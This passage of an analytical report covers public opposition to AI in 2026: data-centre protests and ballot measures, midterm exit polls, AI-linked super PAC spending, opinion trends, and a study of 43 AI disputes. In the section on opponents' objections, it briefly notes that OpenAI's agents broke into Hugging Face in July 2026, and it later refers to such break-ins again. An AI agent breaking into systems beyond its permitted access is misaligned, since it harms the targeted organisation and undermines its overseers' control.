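Frontier safety bills have had lopsided votes too. Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) reports votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. But a near-unanimous vote on a technical bill can also mean that few constituents were paying attention. The lobbying over the RAISE Act was fiercer, and industry later spent heavily against its sponsor, Alex Bores, in a congressional primary.

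SB 1047 is the best evidence that catastrophic risk could attract wider support by itself. Actors and women's groups asked for the bill, which dealt with weapons and cyberattacks, although they had nothing particular to gain from it. But these supporters were well-known individuals and organised groups, and there was no comparable mass campaign. In the fight over pre-emption, frontier laws survived largely because they were grouped with laws on children, fraud and deepfakes, which had many more defenders.

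That protection may not last if Congress separates them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has proposed a state law on safety protocols and told a panel in December 2026 that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

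## Data centres and the 2026 United States elections

The White House's March 2026 plan for overriding state AI laws left local authorities free to decide where data centres go. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling equipment to run them, and the largest ones train and run frontier models. Opposition to data centres has become the largest mass contestation connected with AI, while hardly anyone outside politics and the industry has campaigned about compute thresholds.

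In July 2026, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states. In *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, the newsletter writer Alberto (2026) describes a petition against one proposed data centre in Prince George's County, Maryland, that gathered over 20,000 signatures in two weeks. The main petition to save GPT-4o, which drew on users worldwide, had only about 24,000 signatures by October 2026.

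### How opinion turned

Gallup first asked about local AI data centres in March 2026. Of 1,000 adults, 71% opposed building one in their area (48% strongly), while about a quarter were in favour. Roughly half of the opponents said data centres use too many resources, with 18% citing water and 18% energy. About a fifth cited quality of life and another fifth economic worries, and some mentioned pollution or utility bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

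Gallup has no earlier figure for comparison, but Marquette Law School's polls of Wisconsin voters show a rapid change in opinion. In four months, the share who thought the costs of large data centres outweigh their benefits rose by 15 points, far more than chance would explain.

| Wisconsin voters who think costs outweigh benefits | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 70% |
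| Republicans | 53% | 55% |
| Independents | 55% | 76% |
| Democrats | 56% | 85% |

Democrats and Republicans held almost the same views on data centres in an October survey, but by February they were 30 points apart. Local experience can't easily explain the gap, because noise and electricity bills affect both parties' voters equally. In December, between the two surveys, Senator Bernie Sanders and more than 230 environmental groups called for a national halt to construction, while President Trump was promoting construction. Some Democrats probably learned which side to take from politicians and campaigners. If so, organised opposition caused some of the hostility recorded in polls, rather than growing out of it.

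In Virginia, long the centre of the American data-centre industry, the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School found that the share of voters comfortable with a data centre in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. Most also thought data centres raised home energy bills (57%) and damaged the local environment (59%). In Loudoun County, data centres help pay for schools and keep property taxes down, yet 51% of residents believed data centres were making their tax bills worse. This may be because people who already distrust an industry are reluctant to credit it with any benefit.

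### Projects blocked and delayed

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted measure of the opposition's effect. It estimates that local opposition, moratoria and lawsuits blocked or delayed American projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Blocked projects were refused by officials or withdrawn by the developer, while delayed projects may still go ahead. Delays accounted for $46 billion of the $64 billion in its first report, in early 2025.

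These are the announced values of the projects, not losses, and a few very large proposals can make up most of the total. A blocked project can also reappear nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against Project Blue, a campus linked to Amazon, and the developer then obtained zoning from the surrounding county. 10a Labs sells security research, so it may have an interest in making the risk to developers look large.

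The best-known defeat was the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, a $24.7 billion plan for 37 buildings on 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. Landowners proposed it in 2021. Supporters expected large tax revenues, while opponents objected to the loss of countryside and the effect on the battlefield. The chair of the county's Board of Supervisors, who backed the plan, lost her party's primary to a critic of it in June 2023. That December, shortly before she left office, the board voted four to three to approve the rezoning after a hearing that lasted about 27 hours.

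Residents and a battlefield preservation group sued. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given the public proper notice of the hearing. The county appealed, but in April 2026 the board voted unanimously to stop defending the case, having spent $1.72 million on it. Compass Datacenters, one of the two developers, abandoned the project two weeks later.

The opponents won by voting out an official and enforcing a rule about public notice. Their campaign began before ChatGPT existed, so anger about frontier models could not have started it, though that anger may have helped sustain it.

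### State moratoria

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on new data centres, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that communities across the country then turned to local ballot measures. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had passed the first such measure slightly earlier, requiring the city to get their approval before creating special tax districts for projects worth more than $10 million. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records the result as 2,710 votes to 1,371.

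New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centres. Its legislature passed a one-year pause in June. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that suspended certain state environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more while regulators wrote environmental standards. The order did not stop smaller projects or close existing data centres.

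Hochul had been more lenient with frontier models. She signed the RAISE Act expecting amendments, and these removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases. She may have had good reasons for both decisions, but we would expect the same decisions if politicians feel more public pressure over electricity and land than over AI safety.

In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the state would stop approving new data centres until officials had audited their connections to the grid. He had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development.

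### Counting the votes of 3 November

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and communities in ten states voted on data centres. News outlets reported different totals for these local measures because they counted different things, and some published theirs before officials had finished counting votes.

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which appeared about two weeks later, gives the most reliable total. By then, officials had counted the votes on all 41 measures, and voters had chosen new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of large industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, including votes such as Port Washington's. The research firm Redbud Consulting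 includes a few more measures in its tally. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported Redbud's total of 45 measures, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 approvals.

The figure of 44 of 47 comes from Slade, Stockton and colleagues at More Perfect Union, a progressive news outlet. They also wrote that all but one of the 47 had passed and that eight were still being counted. These three claims can't all be true. Their 44 matches Redbud's count of approvals and their 47 matches Ballotpedia's total for the year, so the fraction may combine two tallies.

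| Measures that went against the industry | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 40 of 41 | Local measures on 3 November, after officials had counted them all |
| 46 of 47 | Measures decided on any date in 2026, up to 4 November |
| 44 of 45 | Redbud's wider list of November measures |
| 44 of 47 | More Perfect Union's figure, probably a mixture |

None of these totals came from certified results. Ohio had about half of the measures, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) noted that the state's results were unofficial until county election boards confirmed them. Certification was unlikely to change much, given margins like those in Sunbury, where a ban passed with 79% of the vote, and Perry, where restrictions passed with 87%.

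Only some of the 40 successes were bans. Many of the measures apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last for 180 days. Others require public hearings or voter approval. WVXU also includes votes to recall officials who had supported data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is therefore a misleading headline. Towns, cities and counties voted, not states, and the industry won the only vote in North Dakota.

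Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restrictions. If turnout was similar to the 2022 midterms, when roughly 112 million Americans voted, only about one voter in 420 took part in a local vote on data centres. Residents had often organised to get the question on the ballot, and more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The places that voted were probably unusual in how well opponents had organised, but not in what people thought, since a national exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community.

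### What the 56% figure measured

After the election, many outlets reported that 56% of voters had called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, attribute the figure to an NBC News exit poll and report that 23% answered "crucial" and 33% "major".

The polling company SSRS carried out the interviews. SSRS (2025) described its Voter Poll as a joint project for the Associated Press and the five big television news networks, including NBC and CBS. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) confirms that SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several outlets in 2026, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this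 figure very probably comes from the same poll, so it doesn't independently confirm NBC's.

The outlets also described the question's subject differently. Nazzaro and Frazin said it was data centres, CBS News said "AI data centers", and Slade and colleagues said AI. Voters worried about a substation or about superintelligence could both have answered "major", so we can't tell from the figure how many people voted with frontier models in mind.

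Voters could also call as many issues "major" as they liked. Around nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and a similar share said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). The 56% is low by comparison. When voters had to choose their single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

Polls from before the election also found that AI and data centres mattered to many voters but were the deciding issue for few. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues, while the economy came first with 84%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign, 42% of registered voters said limiting data-centre construction was very important or the most important issue (*Nine things on US voters'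 minds in midterm elections* (2026)). But when the same poll asked for one deciding issue, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, leaving at most 13% for all other issues, including AI.

### Did data centres decide the major races?

Democrats who campaigned against data centres won some of the election's most surprising races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium and defeated Governor Abbott. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wanted to pause construction, won the governorship of Georgia. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 winning congressional candidates supported a national moratorium, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans.

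We can't tell from a list of winners why they won. To judge the policy's effect, we would also need to know how many candidates who supported it lost, and how well Democrats did when they hardly mentioned it. The party did well almost everywhere. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports Senate gains in Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina as well as Texas and Ohio. About seven in ten voters under 30 backed Democrats for the House, after splitting almost evenly in the 2024 presidential election.

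President Trump's unpopularity explains much of this. Only 38% of voters approved of his performance in early exit polls, most had suffered from inflation, and most opposed his war with Iran. CBS News (2026) concluded that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of those who had voted or planned to said they were voting against him. Voters' answers don't support the investment analyst quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, who thought the election looked more like a referendum on AI.

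*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) provides the best evidence for a separate effect. Its survey of 1,000 adults in August found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But the article does not report accounting for views of Trump or the economy, which could make someone both dislike a Trump-backed industry and vote Democratic. It says only that the issue "may have contributed", which is more cautious than its headline.

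Data centres could still have decided a close race. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, so the race would have been tied if about 2.5 in every 100 voters had switched from Brown to Husted. The Republican senatorial campaign committee had warned earlier that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". But Brown had already represented Ohio in the Senate, and he benefited from the national swing. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose college polled the state in October, warned against a simple causal explanation of the result.

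The Texas result is even harder to interpret because both candidates for governor, Abbott and Hinojosa, had promised limits. Hinojosa said Abbott's pause was a pause "in name only", and a campaign group found that the state was still issuing some permits. Nationally, most Republican voters opposed a data centre near them but still voted for Republican candidates, which suggests the issue seldom outweighed party loyalty.

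Data centres may have had their clearest electoral effect in the less prominent races for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025) reported that Georgia Power's bills had risen six times in two years. Democrats won two of the commission's five seats in 2025, then took a third and gained control in 2026. Even there, data centres are only one cause of higher bills, along with grid modernisation and protection against storms and wildfires. Ruddock (2026), who is sympathetic to the campaigners, concedes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a statewide or national victory rarely depends on one issue.

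### The AI industry's election money

Two rival networks of super PACs, which can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation. They spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
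| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, came second in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him, while Public First, which supported him, had spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the race is poor evidence that supporting AI regulation loses votes.

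Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, with two of its super PACs putting $4.8 million into supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews attacked Graham over data centres rather than AI safety, although Graham's backers cared mainly about regulation.

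Most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, according to Fortune's tally of the closest races. A swing against all Republicans explains these results more simply than Public First's account, which described the night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". If voters had been choosing between light and strict AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's.

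Capital B reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI but has many other political interests, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, six times as much as both AI-linked super PAC networks spent on congressional seats. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What opponents object to

The fourth step in the claim that elite decisions cause backlash is that people direct their demands at those decisions and their makers. Opponents of data centres might object to frontier AI decisions, to the centres' effects on their land and bills, or to AI companies in general.

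When people explain their views in their own words, they mostly mention local effects. In The Conversation's August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Local and financial effects came up about four times as often as AI itself. One person in the last group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to a demand about release decisions, but this was one answer from a small minority.

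The measures also concern local effects. Ohio's sets limits in megawatts, and one in Kansas puts a ten-year ban on any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. None of the measures described in news coverage would require a company to test a model or change a safety threshold.

But people's views of AI do affect how they see data centres. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, and those who thought it would help society were more open to one. This makes sense even if local effects are the main complaint, because people who value what a data centre produces have more reason to put up with its noise. A local dispute may also turn people against AI, and as Alberto points out, the polls don't show which attitude came first.

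An experiment could separate these motives by describing the same building, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills, as a site for training AI, a store for family photographs or a factory. Any extra opposition to the AI site would come from attitudes to AI. Telling some participants that the AI company had passed independent safety tests would show whether the company's decisions also affected opposition.

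The timing also fits local grievances better. Most of the change in Wisconsin and Virginia came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In March, Gallup found 71% opposed to a local data centre. In August, The Conversation's survey found 65% and one by the news site Heatmap found 75%. The two August results differ from each other by more than either differs from Gallup's, so the polls can't show whether the break-in added to the change.

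Some opponents have wider aims. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, said in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) that people were concerned about the power of technology companies as well as energy bills and health, and that blocking a building gave them a tangible way to fight back. In Memphis, Black-led groups have challenged both the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight. Capital B connects the national movement with Black-led groups' long-standing demand for a say in what companies build near them. This grievance is procedural, but it concerns the location of data centres rather than the models they run.

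Senator Sanders has tried to connect data centres to AI regulation more directly. A bill he introduced in March 2026 would halt construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. If local groups adopted this condition, their campaigns would become a way to influence frontier companies, and the rival explanation, that people are angry about local effects, would be weaker. Conserve Ohio, which helped ten communities write successful charter amendments, instead wants more local bans and an amendment to the state constitution.

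On this evidence, opponents of data centres object mainly to their effects on land use, resources and bills. Distrust of AI companies adds to the opposition, but the companies' decisions about releases and safety thresholds contribute little. The fourth step therefore fails for most opponents, though not all.

However, the opposition counts as backlash under the definition that does not require a wish to return to the past. It has entered mainstream politics and seeks to reverse a building programme already under way. Voters have also taken decisions away from the councils that usually make them, by writing bans into city charters and requiring referendums. The backlash is against how the industry builds data centres, though, rather than how it decides what is safe.

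### The effect on computing power

Opponents of data centres could still limit frontier AI without intending to, because companies need more data centres to train larger models. The size of the effect depends on where the restrictions apply.

A 25-megawatt cap would constrain frontier training. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre at the cap could run about 18,000 chips. It would take around 160 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in American state laws. The 1.3-gigawatt site under construction for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington could do the same work in about three days. Newer chips would shorten both times but not change the ratio. A company facing such a cap would probably build elsewhere, so a town's ban mainly changes where computation happens.

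The November measures will also have little effect on projects that already have approval. WVXU expected most permitted projects in Ohio to proceed as planned, and National Law Review notes that state law often protects existing approvals. Finished data centres may become more valuable because new limits reduce their competition. This could give the largest AI companies an advantage over newcomers if they have already secured their computing power.

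Statewide moratoria matter more. Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, reports that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. A long halt there could delay many projects, but developers might move some of them to other states. Hinojosa had not yet taken office when she repeated her promise. The details of any moratorium will determine whether it covers projects that already have land, permits and a grid connection.

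Opponents have continued to campaign since the elections. On 9 November, a committee of the Indianapolis council voted 11–2 to recommend refusing about $113 million in tax breaks for a data centre. The full council was due to vote in December. Campaigners in Ohio were still collecting signatures for a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, after missing the July deadline for the 2026 ballot. More local votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December. Meanwhile, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

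### Opposition in India and the Philippines

Companies that did move abroad might still face protest. In Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, Google's plan for a one-gigawatt AI data centre drew opposition from communist parties, student organisations and human rights campaigners. They complained about secrecy, the loss of land and shortages of water and electricity. In September 2026, opponents held a "People's Convention on AI Data Centers" and demanded a moratorium. By then, the state government had approved more than 6.5 gigawatts of such projects in the city.

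In the Philippines, farmers and Indigenous Aeta communities have petitioned against a 1,600-hectare AI industrial hub in New Clark City, north of Manila. They fear losing ancestral land and livelihoods, and other protesters see the project as a threat to national sovereignty. The Aeta's grievances differ from those of Americans worried about electricity bills, but both groups are contesting who bears the burdens of building AI, rather than how dangerous a model a company may release.

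## What contestation has won, and how long it lasts

Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local votes in November 2026. ChatGPT users also forced a change when they got GPT-4o back in August 2025, but they lost it again six months later. The last step in the backlash claim is that public demands persist and force changes, so the evidence has to cover how long hostile opinion, campaign groups and concessions each last.

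### How steady hostile opinion has been

Pew Research Center has the longest series of survey results. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The exact questions and dates are in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes its yearly survey with Bentley University, and Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports results from YouGov and from a Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29.

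| What people said | Share who said it |
|---|---|
| The increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
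| They have a negative view of AI (YouGov, in Axios) | 34% (2023), just over 50% (May 2026) |
| They feel hopeful about AI (Gallup, ages 14 to 29, in Axios) | 18% (2026) |

Of the 15-point rise between Pew's endpoints, 14 points came between December 2022 and August 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so opinion shifted as Americans were getting to know chatbots, long before the disputes over GPT-4o or Astra. The 2021 question included a short explanation of AI that Pew later dropped, but that can't account for the jump, because the result barely changed between 2021 and 2022.

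The levels differ mainly because the questions do. In five weeks of early 2026, three pollsters found that 40%, 46% and 55% of Americans were negative about AI:

- Pew's 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, according to Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*. People could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", as Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) notes.
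- NBC News asked registered voters for their general view of AI, and 46% had a negative one (Angelo, 2026, in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*).
- Quinnipiac's 55% had to choose between more harm and more good, unless they declined to give an opinion.

A middle answer seems to attract more mild optimists than mild pessimists. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% gave a negative answer, and 9% gave a positive one. Quinnipiac's March poll had no middle answer, and its negative share was 16 points higher while its positive share was 25 points higher. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the 9% figure probably overstates how uniformly hostile Americans are.

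The trends are harder to reconcile. Between 2023 and 2025, the Bentley-Gallup figure fell by nine points and Pew's by two. Over roughly the next year, Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points, Bentley-Gallup's by eight and Pew's by two. Part of Quinnipiac's increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. I know of no explanation that fits all three series.

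Pew's flat total also combines large, opposite changes by age. From 2023 to 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup also found the largest recent increase among the young, from 36% to 47% in a year. Young adults will be voting for longest, so their hostility could matter for decades if it lasts. But about two in five of the adults who were under 30 in 2021 had turned 30 by 2026, so the increase may partly reflect a new set of young adults rather than a change of mind.

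To find out whether individuals stay hostile to AI, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Pew draws everyone it surveys from a standing panel, so it could do this, but its published trend compares only totals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July. Its tables break down the results by party, age and use of AI, but don't show how many individuals changed their answers. If a fifth of worried people stopped worrying and an equal number of others started, the totals would be identical. There is therefore good evidence that hostile opinion lasts in the country as a whole, but only weak evidence that it lasts in any particular person.

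### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

Hostile opinion can last for years without affecting an election. Before the midterms, AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues in Pew's survey, and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Afterwards, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

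Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most of whom named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. The CBS News exit poll found the same top two issues, but SSRS interviewed voters for both organisations, so their agreement adds little. Cygnal's 1% is more useful because it comes from a separate poll. It is consistent with the CBS News finding that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, since a major factor need not be the main one.

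The Cygnal poll also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's chief executive, presented these results at a webinar without giving the questions' exact wording. The results suggest a politician who wants to regulate AI would meet little public resistance but would not gain many votes. These conditions favour the quiet politics Culpepper describes, in which organised companies have the most influence over the details.

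Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same webinar that voters felt the world "was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any specific thing AI was doing. Anger this general could last a long time, because no company or official can remove it with a concession, but it is also hard to turn into a demand.

### Two theories of how concern changes

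The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to many problems follows a cycle, which he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. Experts and campaigners are worried about a problem, but the public has hardly noticed it.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that they would bear some of the cost themselves.
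4. They get discouraged or bored, or avoid thinking about it, and attention declines.
5. Another issue takes over, although the laws and agencies created in the meantime often keep working.

Downs expected public attention to a problem to fade when most people don't suffer much from it, when its causes also benefit many people, and when it stops being exciting. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned about their own jobs. The share of Americans who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51% in a year. AI meets the third condition less well, because new models and break-ins keep it exciting. Attention to data centres may last even longer, because people receive unwelcome electricity bills every month.

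The Bentley-Gallup series measures opinion, whereas Downs was writing about attention, so it is a limited test of his cycle, even though it looks a little like one that faded and started again. People can keep disliking something after they stop thinking about it. Nationally, AI has never ranked high among voters' priorities, so it has little attention to lose. A better test will come when limits on AI have visible costs, such as lost tax revenue or more expensive services, because Downs would expect support for those limits to weaken.

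The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed a different mechanism in 1995. He compared the public to a thermostat, which keeps the heat on only until the room is warm enough. In his model, R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have and R is their demand for more. Suppose voters want AI rules with a strictness of 70 on a scale of 100 and the current rules are at 20, so their demand for more is 50. A new law that raises strictness to 50 cuts that demand to 20, though voters are no less worried about AI. If an accident then raised the level voters want to 90, demand would rise to 40.

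Wlezien studied American public opinion on government spending and found that when the government spent more on defence, for example, fewer people wanted further increases, and when it spent less, more people did. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, demand for regulation will fall after governments regulate and rise if they weaken their rules.

The evidence so far fits loosely. The share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University. During that time, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court, a federal move against regulation that should increase demand for it. However, California and New York also passed laws on frontier AI, and views of AI worsened. People may have wanted stricter rules because they had become more worried, regardless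 of what the government did.

The thermostatic model also requires the public to perceive policy accurately. Few voters follow AI law closely enough to tell a binding rule from a voluntary one. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 could therefore reduce demand for regulation without restricting anyone, if people believed it was a real safeguard.

If Congress does nothing, Downs would expect attention to fade, while Wlezien would expect people to keep asking for regulation. A strong federal law would do less to distinguish the two theories, because both predict a decline after it. Illinois offers an easier test, since its audit requirement begins in 2028. Pollsters could ask people there and in a neighbouring state, before and after the requirement begins, whether AI companies face too little regulation. If the share saying yes fell only in Illinois,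 that would support Wlezien's thermostatic model, whereas an equal fall in both states would support Downs.

### How long campaigns survive

Campaigns tend to last when they have something to do between crises. Opponents of the Prince William Digital Gateway kept campaigning from 2021 to 2026, helped by a series of hearings, elections and court dates. Conserve Ohio missed its deadline for a statewide vote in 2026 but continued collecting signatures for a later one. Campaigners against a model release have no similar schedule of events, because the company can launch with a few days' notice and no hearing.

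However, how long a campaign lasts is a poor measure of its strength. PauseAI has been active since 2023, and people were still signing the main GPT-4o petition in October 2026, eight months after the model's second withdrawal. Yet both campaigns have struggled to bring more than a few dozen people to a street protest.

Money helps some groups last. Public First could spend heavily on the 2026 elections because Anthropic supported it, and it may be able to again in 2028. But a campaign for safeguards that depends on a frontier developer's money can last only as long as the developer chooses to fund it, and it has a reason to avoid demands the developer dislikes.

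Pi and colleagues argue that individual disputes remain isolated unless somebody maintains shared resources, such as records of harm, legal tools and networks of experienced campaigners. This seems right for data centres, where one town can copy another's ballot measure. Frontier safety campaigners have a harder time building these resources, because there are only a few companies and their most important decisions differ from one model to the next.

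### What 43 disputes achieved

The most systematic evidence on what people win comes from Pi and colleagues. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue", which returned 296 results. They added cases from the news and two earlier studies, then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed nothing further, which left 43 cases.

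The demands came from affected individuals, public-interest organisations, workers and their unions or professional bodies, and regulators. Regulators usually hold power over companies, but Pi and colleagues count them as challengers when national borders or gaps in the law prevent them from enforcing a decision.

The companies and authorities responded in six main ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
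| Deny responsibility | Workday, whose software screens job applicants, said that employers made the hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a self-driving car company, initially left out of a report to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who can challenge them | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
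| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, called an algorithm that graded school-leavers "robust" |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas gave back pay to people whose care it had cut, but resisted an audit of the algorithm |

Courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's arguments. But even a losing argument can help a company, because the company's opponents must spend time and money defeating it.

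Outcomes fall into four levels. Individuals may get compensation or have a decision corrected. An institution may repair or abandon a system. A dispute may produce structural change, such as the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. A dispute may also change very little. These levels don't follow a fixed order. For example, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, restricted minors' access before any of the families suing it had won a case.

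Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affect the outcome:

- whether the harm is tangible and traceable to someone;
- whether challengers form a visible coalition;
- what it would cost the institution to give in, and whether it has an alternative;
- whether anyone can enforce a decision;
- how the challengers frame their complaint.

Four disputes ended within the year they began, including those over the British exam algorithm and an eating-disorder charity's chatbot. In each, the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and the institution had an easy alternative, as the British government did with teachers' grades. Strength in one of these factors can't make up for weakness in another.

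Three well-publicised campaigns achieved almost nothing. They opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and the training of models larger than GPT-4. In all three, the feared harm had mostly not happened yet, and the demand threatened something the institution valued highly. Most demands about frontier safety have the same two weaknesses, but the complaints about Grok's sexualised images had neither.

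### Why the study has no success rate

The share of victories among the 43 cases is not a meaningful estimate of how often contestation succeeds. Disputes usually reach a database or newspaper because something notable happened, such as a win. Suppose people start 1,000 campaigns and 100 succeed. If journalists cover half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, researchers will find 50 successes and 45 failures, which gives a success rate of 53% instead of the true 10%.

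One of the study's sources adds to this bias because it is a collection of institutions' decisions to discontinue algorithmic systems, so its cases were included partly because the institution had given something up. For some complaints, the bias could also favor failures, since a company that quietly refunds a customer or fixes a fault may never appear in the news. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

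How the cases were selected also limits what the study can show about causes. Nearly all of them were visible in the media, so there is little basis for comparing them with disputes that nobody reported. Visibility might help much more or much less than the cases suggest. Pi and colleagues call their work exploratory and don't claim a success rate. To estimate one, researchers would need a list of disputes identified before anyone knew the results, such as every lawsuit filed against AI companies in a given year.

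### Google and Project Maven

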